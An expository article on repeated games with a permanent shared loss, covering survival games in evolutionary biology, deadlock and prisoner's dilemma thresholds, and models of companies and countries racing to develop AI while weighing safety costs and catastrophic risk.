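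If P is negative, the loss can undo cooperation that would otherwise be stable. Subtracting 2 from the standard payoffs gives 3, 1, −1 and −2. At a δ of 0.6, cooperation is then worth 2.5, while defecting without a loss is worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, because endless mutual defection follows. If defecting ends the game, the defector gets 3 and avoids that punishment. With independent losses, cooperation fails once x exceeds about 0.37. Whether a shared danger stabilises an agreement can therefore depend on whether the parties would prefer life after the agreement's collapse to no future at all.

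When P is positive, the loss lets players use shorter punishments. Suppose that after any defection from the agreement both players defect for a fixed number of rounds and then cooperate again. At a δ of 0.9 and without a loss, one round of punishment doesn't deter defection, because defecting is worth 5 + 0.9 × (1 + 27) = 30.2 and cooperating is worth 30. Two rounds do. With an x of 0.05 and independent losses, one round is enough, since a defector gets only 26.7. Players still need some punishment at that loss share, since it is below the 0.074 that would make punishment unnecessary, but they don't need the permanent breakdown that grim trigger threatens.

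### Survival games in evolutionary biology

Biologists have studied a related problem in which the payoffs are chances of survival, usually for a pair of animals facing repeated danger, such as cold nights or attacks by a predator. Exploiting a partner may help an animal survive one night, but if the partner dies, the animal loses its help on later nights.

*A two-player iterated survival game* (Wakeley and Nowak, 2019) models this as a game with a fixed number of steps. T, R, P and S are an individual's chances of surviving each step. The two players survive or die independently, and if one dies, the other faces the remaining steps alone, with a separate chance of surviving each one. Each individual always cooperates or always defects, so nobody retaliates. The payoff from the whole game is the chance of surviving to the end.

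Cooperation wins in a long enough game if two cooperators are more likely to both survive a step than any other pair, and more likely than a lone individual of either type is to survive one. In symbols, this means that R² exceeds TS and both lone survival chances. Wakeley and Nowak calculated that R² exceeds TS in 90 per cent of the possible survival games that are prisoner's dilemmas. It does so in all of them if R is at least the average of T and S, a common extra condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names after Rapoport, Chammah and Axelrod.

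In one example, T is 0.9, R is 0.8, P is 0.7 and S is 0.6, and anyone left alone has a 0.3 chance of survival. The formulas give these chances of surviving the whole game.

| Steps | Cooperator with cooperator | Defector with cooperator | Cooperator with defector | Defector with defector | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 0.373 | 0.353 | 0.190 | 0.218 | Stag hunt |
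| 6 | 0.101 | 0.061 | 0.031 | 0.028 | Harmony game |

In any single step with the same partner, a defector is safer than a cooperator. But defecting raises the partner's chance of dying in that step from 20 to 40 per cent, and a defector whose partner dies has little chance of surviving alone. In a three-step game, this already makes it a mistake to defect against a cooperator. With five or more steps, cooperating is better even against a defector, so the game becomes a harmony game, in which cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

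The game changes more slowly if the familiar payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are rescaled to survival chances of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.94, with 0.9 for a lone individual. At first, lengthening the game increases the cooperators' disadvantage. The game then turns into chicken, and by 60 steps it is a harmony game.

The results depend heavily on how dangerous it is to be alone. In another example, cooperation starts out as the better choice against either type of partner, but lone individuals have a 0.9 chance of surviving each step, higher than anyone has in a pair. As the game gets longer, it becomes a prisoner's dilemma, because losing a partner is an advantage and defectors lose theirs sooner.

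Salagnac and Wakeley (2021), in *The consequences of switching strategies in a two-player iterated survival game*, let individuals choose when to switch from cooperation to defection. Defecting is always the better choice in the last step of a survival dilemma, since there is no later step in which to need a partner. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma of known length, that would unravel cooperation back to the first round, but in the survival game the unravelling can stop partway. With the rescaled payoffs and a lone survival chance of 0.8, their formula shows that the best reply to a permanent cooperator is to defect only in the last six steps, whether the game has 50 steps or 500. If the lone survival chance is above about 0.95, the best reply is to defect throughout.

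When both individuals choose, the condition for stable cooperation is stricter. With the same payoffs, cooperating until the last step is an equilibrium only if a lone individual's chance of survival is below about 0.32. In part of the range above that, no number of final defections is stable, because if both individuals plan the same number, each would gain by defecting either once more or once less.

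A permanent loss can also stop backward induction when the players share it. Suppose the payoffs are 15, 13, 11 and 10, δ is 0.9, and the loss share is 0.1 whether one player defects or both do. Both defect in the last round because there is no future to protect. The future is worth 11 with one round still to come and 19.9 with two. In both cases, the discounted loss from destroying a tenth of it is smaller than the gain of 2 from defecting, so both players defect again. With three rounds to come, the future is worth 27.1 and the discounted loss is 2.4. The players can therefore cooperate in every round except the last three. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a loss share of 0.1 is too small to prevent the usual unravelling.

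### When hardship helps cooperators

In *High Cost of Survival Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation*, payoffs have to cover a fixed cost of survival after each round, and each individual again always cooperates or always defects. A population of cooperators can resist a rare defector if the expected length of a cooperative relationship, divided by that of an exploitative one, exceeds T/R.

In the simplest case, cooperators with cooperative partners always survive and exploited cooperators die after one round. A defector then collects T once, while each cooperator in a pair collects R every round, so cooperation is stable if the number of rounds exceeds T/R. If T = 5 and R = 3, two rounds are enough.

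To support cooperation, the payoff needed to survive has to be high enough that exploited cooperators die but low enough that other players live. If it is too low, defectors can exploit the same partner for the whole game, and if it is too high, nobody survives the first round. *Binary birth-death dynamics and the expansion of cooperation* (2014) similarly reports that cooperation did best at intermediate thresholds in simulations where individuals play with four neighbours and die if their total payoff falls below the threshold.

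A simulation in the 2025 paper shows that a small change in the survival cost can determine which strategy prevails. It starts with 1,000 individuals, 30 per cent of them cooperators, and payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. At a survival cost of 1, exploited cooperators earn just enough to survive, and defectors take over. At a cost of 2, exploited cooperators die, and cooperation becomes predominant after an early advantage for the defectors.

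The rule compares cooperators with a rare defector, so it doesn't explain how cooperation begins. A lone cooperator among defectors dies after getting S once, which is less than a defector gets, so defection can also be stable. In *Survivor's dilemma*, Kayser and Lampert (2021) study this problem with a model in which reproductive success depends on expected lifespan. With two players, the share of cooperators needed at the start falls as the benefit of cooperation rises relative to its cost and as the environment becomes less volatile. With a third player, cooperation can sometimes spread in a population that begins with no cooperators. The effect of volatility suggests that not every kind of danger favours cooperation.

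### A partner's death and a shared loss

The rule from the 2025 paper is also the threshold for cooperation without punishment in the share-loss model. In both models, defection gives a higher payoff per round over a shorter time. δ can be read as the chance that the game continues, and x as the chance that a defection ends it. If δ is 0.9, cooperation lasts ten rounds on average. If one player defects in every round and x is 0.074, the game lasts about six rounds on average. The ratio of these lengths, 5/3, equals T/R, so the player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

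The two models differ in why that time is shorter. A shared catastrophe ends the defector's prospects directly, while in a survival game his defection endangers his partner and often makes him safer. He suffers only because he needed the partner, which Kayser and Lampert call an indirect punishment. It doesn't require anyone to retaliate, but it works only if the defector can't do well alone or find someone else to exploit. Neither alternative would help a defector who destroys a shared future.

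If a lone individual has no chance of surviving, the difference almost disappears. Either player's death then soon kills the other, so the chance that both survive is what matters before the last step. In the rescaled example, that chance is 0.941 per step if both cooperate and 0.931 if one defects. Each defection destroys about 1.1 per cent of the players' shared future and brings the defector no benefit until the last step.

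A player in the share-loss model also cares about his own total payoff, so harming the other player has no value to him, whereas natural selection depends on how well one type does relative to another. Wakeley and Nowak found that in a population of one cooperator and one defector, selection works against the cooperator if S is below T, however long the game lasts. Defecting may lower both individuals' chances of survival, but it lowers the cooperator's more. Rivals who care mainly about staying ahead of each other resemble this small population, and a shared loss would deter them less than the thresholds imply.

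The 2025 paper also considers larger groups, where its model comes closest to a shared loss. One defector can reduce the survival chances of all the cooperators around him, leaving fewer of them to benefit him later. Cooperation is stable if the benefit each cooperator provides, multiplied by the number of cooperators and by the drop in their expected survival time, exceeds what a player gives up by cooperating. Groups that are barely surviving meet this condition most easily, because a single defection endangers everyone.

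## Deadlock with a permanent loss

Two players in deadlock earn more in each round when both defect than when both cooperate, so without a permanent loss they have no reason to agree to cooperate. A permanent loss can give them one, because each round of mutual defection reduces what they can earn later. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players already want an agreement, and a permanent loss can make it easier to keep.

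### When cooperation becomes worth more than mutual defection

Steady cooperation is worth R/(1 − δ), and permanent mutual defection is worth P/(1 − δ(1 − y)). Cooperation is therefore worth more if R(1 − δ + δy) > P(1 − δ), which rearranges to

$$y > \frac{(1-\delta)(P-R)}{\delta R}.$$

The fraction (1 − δ)/δ is again the interest rate per round, and (P − R)/R is the proportion by which mutual defection raises a round's payoff. If mutual defection gives twice the payoff of mutual cooperation, y has to exceed the interest rate.

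That is the case with the payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, where T is 2.4, P is 2, R is 1 and S is 0.6. When δ is 0.9, the interest rate is 11.1 per cent, so cooperation is worth more once y exceeds 0.111. If the losses from two defections are independent, y reaches that level when x is about 0.057.

The table shows the totals of these payoffs over the whole future when each player either always cooperates or always defects. The single-round game is a deadlock in every row.

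| Loss share x | Both cooperate | Defector against cooperator | Cooperator against defector | Both defect | Game over the whole future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 24 | 6 | 20 | Deadlock |
| 0.03 | 10 | 18.9 | 4.7 | 13.1 | Deadlock |
| 0.06 | 10 | 15.6 | 3.9 | 9.8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12.6 | 3.2 | 7.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.2 | 10 | 8.6 | 2.1 | 4.7 | Stag hunt |

### Play at different loss shares

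Below an x of 0.057, both players defect and neither wants an agreement to cooperate. This can be true even when the danger is considerable. If x is a 0.03 chance of extinction, the game has only a 54 per cent chance of surviving ten rounds of mutual defection. Players with a δ of 0.9 still value mutual defection at 13.1, compared with 10 for steady cooperation.

When x is between about 0.057 and 0.069, both players would be better off cooperating, but no strategy can sustain cooperation. At an x of 0.06, cooperation is worth 10 and mutual defection 9.8. A player who breaks an agreement backed by grim trigger gets 2.4 at once and can expect 8.3 from the mutual defection that follows, for a total of 10.7. Permanent mutual defection is the harshest punishment available, but here it is worth almost as much as the agreement. The defector gains 1.4 immediately and loses 0.74 in later rounds. Of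 that loss, 0.54 comes from the destroyed share of the future and only 0.20 from the punishment.

In deadlock, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is a punishment only if the loss makes it worth less than cooperation. At an x of 0.057, cooperation is not yet worth more, so the threat of mutual defection has no force. The threat and the loss together outweigh the gain from defecting only when x reaches about 0.069.

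When x is between 0.069 and about 0.156, the players can sustain cooperation if each expects the other to retaliate. For example, when x is 0.1, a player who defects against grim trigger gets 8.4, instead of the 10 he would get by cooperating. Against someone who never retaliates, he would get 10.5 by defecting once and 12.6 by defecting forever.

The retaliation need not last forever. When x is 0.1, it is enough for both players to defect for one round and then return to cooperation, since the original defector then gets 9.9. Punishment pays each of them 2 for the round instead of 1, but it still hurts them because it destroys 19 per cent of what remains.

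When x is above 0.156, cooperation no longer depends on retaliation. This threshold is the gain from defecting, 1.4, divided by the value of the cooperative future, 9. At an x of 0.2, a player facing an unconditional cooperator gets a total of 10 by cooperating, 9.6 by defecting once, and 8.6 by defecting forever.

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium in all four ranges. Even when x is 0.2, a player who cooperates for one round while the other defects gives up 1.4 in that round and preserves only 0.7 of later value. Two players who expect each other to defect can therefore go on defecting even after the game has become a stag hunt.

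### Taking turns

Players in deadlock could also take turns defecting, with one defecting alone in each round. Under independent losses, this destroys x of the future per round, a little over half as much as mutual defection does. With the payoffs above, each player would average 1.5 per round, and taking turns is never the best option. When x is 0.057, steady cooperation and mutual defection are both worth 10 to each player, while taking turns is worth an average of 9.9.

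Taking turns defecting can be the best arrangement if the payoff from defecting alone is high enough. Suppose T is 5, P is 3, R is 1 and S is 0. At a δ of 0.9, taking turns is worth more than either mutual defection or cooperation when x is between about 0.03 and 0.17. At an x of 0.1, it is worth 13.2 to the average player, compared with 11.1 for mutual defection and 10 for cooperation. It is also stable if the players would respond to a breach by defecting forever, because the player whose turn it is to cooperate expects 11.8 from doing so and 11.1 from refusing. So a growing shared danger may lead players from mutual defection to taking turns before full cooperation becomes worthwhile.

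### Patience and the damage from two defections

The range in which players want cooperation but cannot sustain it is narrow at δ = 0.9 and much wider for impatient players. The table gives the smallest x for each result, with the same payoffs (2.4, 2, 1 and 0.6) and independent losses.

| Discount factor δ | Cooperation is worth more | Grim trigger can sustain it | No punishment is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
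| 0.99 | 0.0051 | 0.0052 | 0.014 |
| 0.9 | 0.057 | 0.069 | 0.156 |
| 0.8 | 0.134 | 0.202 | 0.350 |
| 0.6 | 0.423 | 0.917 | 0.933 |

When δ is 0.6 and x is between 0.42 and 0.92, both players prefer cooperation but cannot sustain it. Below a δ of about 0.58, they cannot sustain it even if one defection destroys everything, because 2.4 now is worth more than 1 in every round. Below 0.5, they would not want to, because a single payoff of 2 is worth more than steady cooperation. Very patient players can nearly always enforce cooperation once they prefer it, even slightly.

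The results also depend on how the damage from two defections combines. If two defections destroy no more than one does, so that y = x, mutual defection is less harmful, and at δ = 0.9 the players prefer cooperation only when x exceeds 0.111. Grim trigger then sustains cooperation from about x = 0.120. The threshold without punishment stays at 0.156.

### The same loss in a prisoner's dilemma

Exchanging R and P turns this deadlock into a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation yields 2 and mutual defection yields 1. The players then prefer mutual cooperation even without a permanent loss, and grim trigger can sustain it at a δ of 0.9. At that δ, an x of 0.022 makes punishment unnecessary. This is a seventh of what deadlock requires, because the gain from defecting against a cooperator falls from 1.4 to 0.4 and the value of the cooperative future doubles from 9 to 18.

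An x of 0.03 is therefore large enough to make unconditional cooperation stable in the prisoner's dilemma, but in deadlock both players still prefer to defect together. Predicting whether rivals will hold back requires estimating both the danger and what they would earn from a contest that went well.

### Technologies that pay when everyone advances

An arms race is often a prisoner's dilemma because the two sides' weapons cancel out, so both spend money and neither gains an advantage. With a commercial technology, however, rivals may each earn more if they all press ahead than if they all hold back, either because better products bring in more customers or because each company saves money by leaving out safety work.

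The payoffs in the example come from a model of the second kind. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which two developers split a benefit of 4 each round in proportion to their speeds. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and has a safety cost of 1, while an unsafe developer moves at speed 1.5 and has no safety cost. If nobody detects unsafe work, the payoffs are as follows.

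| Developers' choices | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe against safe (T) | 4 × 1.5/2.5 | 2.4 |
| Both unsafe (P) | 4/2 | 2 |
| Both safe (R) | 4/2 − 1 | 1 |
| Safe against unsafe (S) | 4/2.5 − 1 | 0.6 |

Two developers at equal speed split the benefit equally whether both are safe or both are unsafe, so P exceeds R by the cost of safety. Any positive cost produces deadlock in this model if unsafe work is faster. The model accounts for the danger that safety work prevents separately, as a risk of disaster.

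The cost of safety then largely determines how much danger the players will tolerate. If it fell from 1 to 0.5, mutual cooperation would give each player 1.5, and at a δ of 0.9 the players would prefer it once x reached about 0.019 instead of 0.057. If the cost rose above 1.8, at the same δ, they would prefer mutual defection even if it destroyed the whole future in the first round. Reducing the cost of safety can therefore turn a deadlock into a game in which both players prefer mutual cooperation, even if the danger stays the same.

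Han and colleagues found a similar progression when they varied the risk that a consistently unsafe developer suffers a disaster and loses its payoff. In their short races, the final prize matters far more than the income from each round. Two unsafe developers finish in two thirds of the time that two safe ones take, so the prize is worth 1.5 times as much to them per round, and a risk of one third cancels this advantage. Below that risk, in the range they call the innovation zone, developers are better off if all are unsafe, and the simulated population becomes unsafe. Between about 0.33 and 0.78, all would do better if everyone were safe, but developers who imitate the most successful ones still tend to become unsafe. Above 0.78, they tend to become safe.

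The paper concludes that enforcing safety in the innovation zone would reduce welfare. However, it measures welfare as the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to anyone else. Two companies may be in deadlock while the people exposed to their technology would much prefer both to hold back.

Fudenberg and Koh assume the same kind of common benefit in a model where capabilities grow continuously. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Because α is greater than β, both firms' profits rise if they advance together. If β were greater, advancing together would lower both profits, and the firms would face a prisoner's dilemma even without any danger.

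Racing increases profits at a rate of α − β. Pacing, which means advancing only as fast as safety does, increases them at g(α − β), where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. The firms therefore do at least as well by pacing once the hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time, reaches (1 − g)(α − β). For example, if racing would raise profits by 10 per cent a year and safety advances at half of full speed, pacing lowers growth by 5 percentage points, so the firms do at least as well by pacing if the hazard rate is at least 5 per cent a year. The calculation uses an average hazard rate, called the effective hazard, because the actual hazard can rise as the firms move further ahead of safety.

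### A risk settled at the end of the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* uses the deadlock payoffs in a race with an expected length of nine rounds and a prize of 100 points. Two players who are always safe tie, so each expects half the prize plus 1 point per round, or 50 + 9 = 59. Two who are always unsafe also tie and would expect half the prize plus 2 points per round, or 50 + 18 = 68, but each loses everything with probability p. Their expected score is therefore (1 − p) × 68, which is below 59 when p exceeds 9/68, or about 13 per cent.

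Such a modest risk is enough because of the prize. Two players each receive half of it whether they both play safe or both play unsafe, so unsafe play raises their total by only 15 per cent, although it doubles their income from the rounds. Without the prize, they would receive 9 points each from safe play and 18 from unsafe play, and safe play would be better only if the risk exceeded 50 per cent. Like a constant added to every round's payoff in the share-loss model, the prize gives the players more to lose without increasing what they gain by defecting together.

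Players can prefer mutual safety and still be unable to sustain it. A player who is always unsafe against an always-safe rival wins the whole prize and can expect (1 − p) × 121.6 points. If players can choose only between always safe and always unsafe, being safe is the best reply to a safe rival only when p is at least 0.515. Being unsafe remains the best reply to an unsafe rival until p reaches 0.921. The race as a whole is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when p is between 0.13 and 0.515, and a stag hunt when p is between 0.515 and 0.921.

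If players can choose other plans, both always being safe is no longer an equilibrium. A player can be unsafe once and safe afterwards, finish half a step ahead of an always-safe rival, and win the whole prize with little risk. According to the paper, this beats always being safe at all three maximum risks in its experiment (10, 60 and 90 per cent).

The 13 per cent risk is not comparable with the x of 0.057 in the share-loss model, because it applies once, to a player who has been unsafe throughout, and takes away points he has already earned. In the share-loss model, losses accumulate each round but do not reduce past earnings. Cooperation overtakes mutual defection at a y of 0.111 per round, which amounts to a 65 per cent chance of losing the future over nine rounds.

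Each player in the experiment also risks only their own points. If either player's disaster ruined both, two unsafe players would each keep their points with probability (1 − p)², and safe play would become better for both once p reached about 7 per cent, instead of 13. An agreement to play safe would then be more valuable, but a lone defection would be no less tempting, because the threshold of 0.515 depends only on the defector's own risk.

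### A player who doubts the danger

The players may disagree about x. Suppose one believes it is 0.1 and the other believes it is 0.02, with the payoffs and δ as before. The worried player values mutual defection at 7.4 and would accept an agreement worth 10. The sceptic values mutual defection at 14.7, so he believes the agreement would leave him 4.7 worse off. Threatening to defect if he defects won't deter him, because he prefers mutual defection to the agreement.

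Oye calls this an asymmetric game of deadlock. He argues that if even one party prefers mutual defection, coordination cannot benefit both, and he doubts that the word "cooperation" still applies. He gives the example of a committed free trader dealing with someone who believes in self-sufficiency and prefers mutual protection to open markets.

A payment might resolve a small disagreement. If the sceptic believed x was 0.05, he would value mutual defection at 10.7, and the worried player, who expects to gain 2.6 from cooperation, could offer him more than the 0.7 he would lose by cooperating. The sceptic would still need a reason not to take the payment and then defect. When he believes x is 0.02, even the worried player's whole gain is too small to compensate him.

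Partial doubt can have nearly the same effect as disbelief. Suppose a player thinks that defection either carries an x of 0.1 in every round or is harmless. If it is harmless, permanent mutual defection is worth 20, so he prefers steady cooperation only if he is at least 79 per cent sure that the danger is real. If the danger were instead that the first defection destroys everything, he would still have to be about 56 per cent sure of it.

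In the prisoner's dilemma, a sceptic doesn't have to be convinced of the danger. He prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection even if x is zero, and if he is patient, he will keep an agreement for fear of losing the other player's cooperation. Rivals can therefore agree to hold back even if they disagree completely about the danger. In deadlock, an agreement is worth having only because of the danger, so evidence about the danger can matter more than any improvement in enforcement.

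## Why racing can survive a large shared risk

If a player's rival is certain to defect, holding back prevents only the damage that the player's own defection would add. So a danger that would deter either of two cooperators from defecting may not deter two defectors, even as they destroy most of the future.

### What restraint saves when the other player defects

Suppose that both players expect mutual defection in every round, which is worth W to each, and one of them considers cooperating once. He would get S in that round instead of P, and the round would destroy a share x of the future instead of y. Cooperating is worth S + δ(1 − x)W and defecting is worth P + δ(1 − y)W, so he keeps defecting if

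$$P - S \;\geq\; \delta(y-x)W.$$

The left side is what a player gives up through restraint, and the right side is what restraint saves. As with defecting against a cooperator, a player who wouldn't gain from one round of restraint wouldn't gain from a longer spell either. The total loss, y, affects this comparison only through the added risk, y − x, and through W. If x and y rise by the same amount, W falls and restraint saves less.

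When a second defection does no further damage (y = x), a player who holds back while the other defects protects none of the future, so mutual defection is an equilibrium however great the danger. The table is for independent losses, payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and δ = 0.9. Holding back for one round against a defector lowers a player's payoff in that round by P − S = 1.

| Loss share x | Loss if both defect, y | Added risk, y − x | Value of mutual defection, W | What one round of restraint saves |
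|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 8.5 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 3.7 | 0.30 |
| 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 2.1 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 1.0 | 0.08 |

The future payoff saved by cooperating against a defector peaks at about a third of the payoff given up. The saving is small at low x because there is little added risk to avoid, and at high x because mutual defectors have so little future left to protect. Against a cooperator, the same danger strongly deters defection. At x = 0.5, a defector would gain 2 and lose 13.5.

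These numbers are an instance of a general limit. Suppose that two defections destroy at most twice as much as one, so that y ≤ 2x, which is true both of independent losses and of losses that don't accumulate. Then y − x is at most y/2. Since W = P/(1 − δ + δy), and P is positive,

$$\delta(y-x)W \;\leq\; \frac{P}{2}\cdot\frac{\delta y}{1-\delta+\delta y} \;<\; \frac{P}{2}.$$

The last step holds because δy is smaller than 1 − δ + δy when δ is below 1. Restraint therefore saves less than P/2. If S is P/2 or lower, a player who shows restraint gives up at least P/2, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every loss share and every level of patience.

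Zero stands for a lost future, so how S compares with P/2 depends on where a player would place being the only one to hold back, on a scale from extinction (zero) to an open contest (P). If he thinks being left behind is as bad as extinction, S is zero, and no shared danger will make him stop while his rival continues. This holds even if two defections do far more than twice the damage of one, because a round that earns him nothing can at best bring him to the next round with the future he already had. If he thinks losing would leave him nearly as well off as an open contest, S is close to P, and a moderate danger may be enough to make him stop.

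### Two stable outcomes

With the standard payoffs, a δ of 0.9 and an x of 0.1, unconditional cooperation is an equilibrium because x exceeds the threshold of 0.074, but mutual defection is also an equilibrium. If each player either always cooperates or always defects, a player gets 30 from mutual cooperation, 26.3 from defecting against a cooperator, 3.7 from mutual defection, and 0 from cooperating against a defector. The choice between these two strategies is therefore a stag hunt, although each round is a prisoner's dilemma.

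Both outcomes are equally rational, since each plan is the best reply to itself. A larger danger lowers the trust a player needs before he cooperates. If he must choose once and for all between the two plans, he should cooperate when x is 0.08 only if he is at least 82 per cent confident that the other player will. When x is 0.1 he needs to be about 50 per cent confident, and when it is 0.2 only 16 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that both outcomes can be equilibria in their continuous-time model, but only at intermediate levels of hazard.

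### When mutual defection breaks down

Adding 10 to each of the standard payoffs gives 15, 13, 11 and 10. S is now well above P/2, and a round of restraint still gives up only 1. At a δ of 0.9 and an x of 0.1, with independent losses, that round preserves 3.3 in future payoffs, so two defectors would each want to stop. Mutual defection is not an equilibrium for any x between about 0.013 and 0.89. Above 0.89 it is an equilibrium again, because a single defector destroys so much of the future that the other player has almost nothing left to save.

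Grim trigger's threat that both players will defect forever stops being credible in the same range, because each player would do better by cooperating for a round. This usually doesn't matter, since unconditional cooperation is stable with these payoffs once x reaches 0.017, and the players therefore don't need a threat.

Between 0.013 and 0.017, however, a player wants to defect if the other cooperates and to cooperate if the other defects. At an x of 0.015, the four totals are 132 for defecting against a cooperator, 130 for mutual cooperation, 88 for cooperating against a defector and 87 for mutual defection, the same order as in the game of chicken. The players can still protect an agreement with a different punishment, in which whoever breaks the agreement must cooperate from then on while the other defects. A player who breaks the agreement then gets 93 in total instead of 130, and once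 the punishment has started, neither player gains by departing from it.

Chicken can also arise over a much wider range if joint defection is far more dangerous than defection by one player. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* uses deadlock payoffs of 2.4, 2, 1 and 0.6. If δ is 0.9, x is 0.05 and y is 0.5, almost all the danger comes from both players racing at once. With those payoffs, racing alone is then worth 16.6, mutual restraint 10, holding back alone 4.1 and racing together 3.6. Each player wants to race alone, but would hold back if sure that the other would race.

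### Many players

Now let n players each bring an independent danger x. If all of them defect, a share (1 − x)ⁿ of the future survives the round. If one holds back, (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹ survives, so his restraint saves

$$x(1-x)^{n-1}.$$

The table uses an x of 0.1 and a δ of 0.9, and assumes that each player earns 1 per round when everyone defects.

| Players | Loss per round if all defect | Share that one player's restraint saves | Value of that share to him |
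|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.066 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.039 | 0.05 |

As the number of players rises from two to ten, the total danger more than triples, but each player's reason to stop falls to a sixth. Each additional defector adds less to the loss than the one before, so the last of n defectors adds at most 1/n of the total. By the same argument as before, his restraint saves less than P/n, where P is what each player gets when everyone races. With ten players, mutual defection therefore survives unless holding back alone is worth more than 90 per cent of P.

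A larger group does less harm when the other players cooperate. A lone defector among nine cooperators still destroys a tenth of his own future, so if T and R are unchanged, the threshold for deterring him is still 0.074. Getting everyone to cooperate is harder. A player who thinks that each of nine others is 95 per cent likely to cooperate should expect all nine to do so only 63 per cent of the time. A single outsider who defects in every round also exposes the rest to a background risk of 0.1, which raises their threshold from 0.074 to 0.156. Their agreement, which needed no enforcement before, now depends on punishment. With seven such outsiders, even grim trigger cannot sustain cooperation.

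### The least worried player

Players may also differ in patience or in how dangerous they think defection is. Cooperation without punishment then requires each player's estimate of x to reach that player's own threshold. With the standard payoffs, the threshold is 0.007 for a player with δ = 0.99 and 0.44 for one with δ = 0.6. If both put x at 0.1, the patient player would never break the agreement, but the impatient one would break it at once if he expected no retaliation.

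Disagreement about the danger has the same effect, and the effect grows with the number of players. Suppose everyone has a δ of 0.9 and estimates of x are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2. The average estimate, 0.1, is above the threshold of 0.074, but each player's estimate has only a 63 per cent chance of exceeding it. The chance that every player's estimate exceeds it is 40 per cent for two players, 10 per cent for five and 1 per cent for ten.

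Once the least worried player defects, the only risk that matters to the others' choice is what their own defection would add. If that added risk, S, is zero, they will defect too, however high they estimate the shared risk to be, so the least worried player in effect decides for everyone.

As in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, punishment can restrain a patient sceptic, but only if someone is willing to punish him, and worried players may not be. With the payoffs 15, 13, 11 and 10, a player who believes x is 0.1 would rather cooperate alone than join in mutual defection. A sceptic who believes x is 0.005, and knows what the other player believes, can then defect without fear of retaliation, so the other player's worry about the danger makes him easier to exploit.

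### What a lone racer stands to gain

People who think that rivals cannot agree to slow AI development often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out this view before rejecting it. In this dilemma, each side would race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human cognitive work, whatever the other did. That is true only if racing alone (T) is better than mutual restraint (R), and most of the dispute is about the size of T relative to R.

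The fullest statement of the prisoner's dilemma is RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), which models two countries that each choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. At equal speed each has an even chance of being first, while a cautious country beats an accelerating one with probability w, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers loss of control, misuse and war. A country that accelerates against a cautious rival therefore gains (0.5 − w)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain exceeds the loss, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If not, it is a coordination game in which mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable.

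If A is 10, B is 4 and w is 0.3, the prize gap is 6, but acceleration raises the chance of winning by only 20 percentage points. The gain from accelerating is therefore 1.2, and a shared cost above that is enough to end the prisoner's dilemma. Despite its title, the RAND study leaves open which of the two games the countries are in. According to the study, the answer depends on what they jointly believe about the risks and the prize.

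Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose in every round until AGI arrives, and give them an income from ordinary AI in the meantime. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, this interim income matters most. Grim trigger can then sustain caution if two cautious countries earn more in the meantime than two accelerating ones. This condition separates a prisoner's dilemma from deadlock. In this model, acceleration decides who wins but doesn't bring AGI closer, because the chance that AGI arrives in a given round is the same whatever the countries do. The model therefore leaves out one of the main reasons for wanting to slow down, which is to delay AGI.

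*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, reaches a similar condition from a simpler game. If one side builds a superintelligence alone, it wins v with probability 1 − q and suffers doom, a loss of d, with probability q. If neither builds, nothing changes. Building alone therefore stops paying when q exceeds

$$q^* = \frac{v}{v+d}.$$

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the probability of doom is below q* and a stag hunt when it is above. The essay is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence cannot work for AI unless the probability of doom is well over 50 per cent. By the formula, q* is 50 per cent only if doom is no worse than winning is good. If doom is 99 times as bad as winning is good, q* is 1 per cent. Ash mainly worried about how bad it would be to lose to a rival who built in secret, but that doesn't affect q*, because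 q* applies to a player whose rival is holding back.

According to the essay, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more, so an agreement should be possible by the AI companies' own estimates. This also requires the companies to think doom is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. One reader pointed out that winning might mean directing the resources of the whole reachable universe, so the value of winning (v) could be as large as the harm from doom (d), although he doubted that real decision-makers think that way. If the gain from winning is larger than the loss from losing, very low risks produce deadlock, in which both sides prefer a race. With a v of 1, a loss of 0.5 for the loser and a d of 9, this happens when the risk (q) is below about 3 per cent, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma only when q is between about 3 and 10 per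 cent.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that winning the race is worth less than it seems. They assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. A rival that knew this would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A state that lost control of its system would face something able to defeat a superpower's armed forces. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country. Each danger grows with the military advantage, and together they push T below R, which makes the race a trust dilemma.

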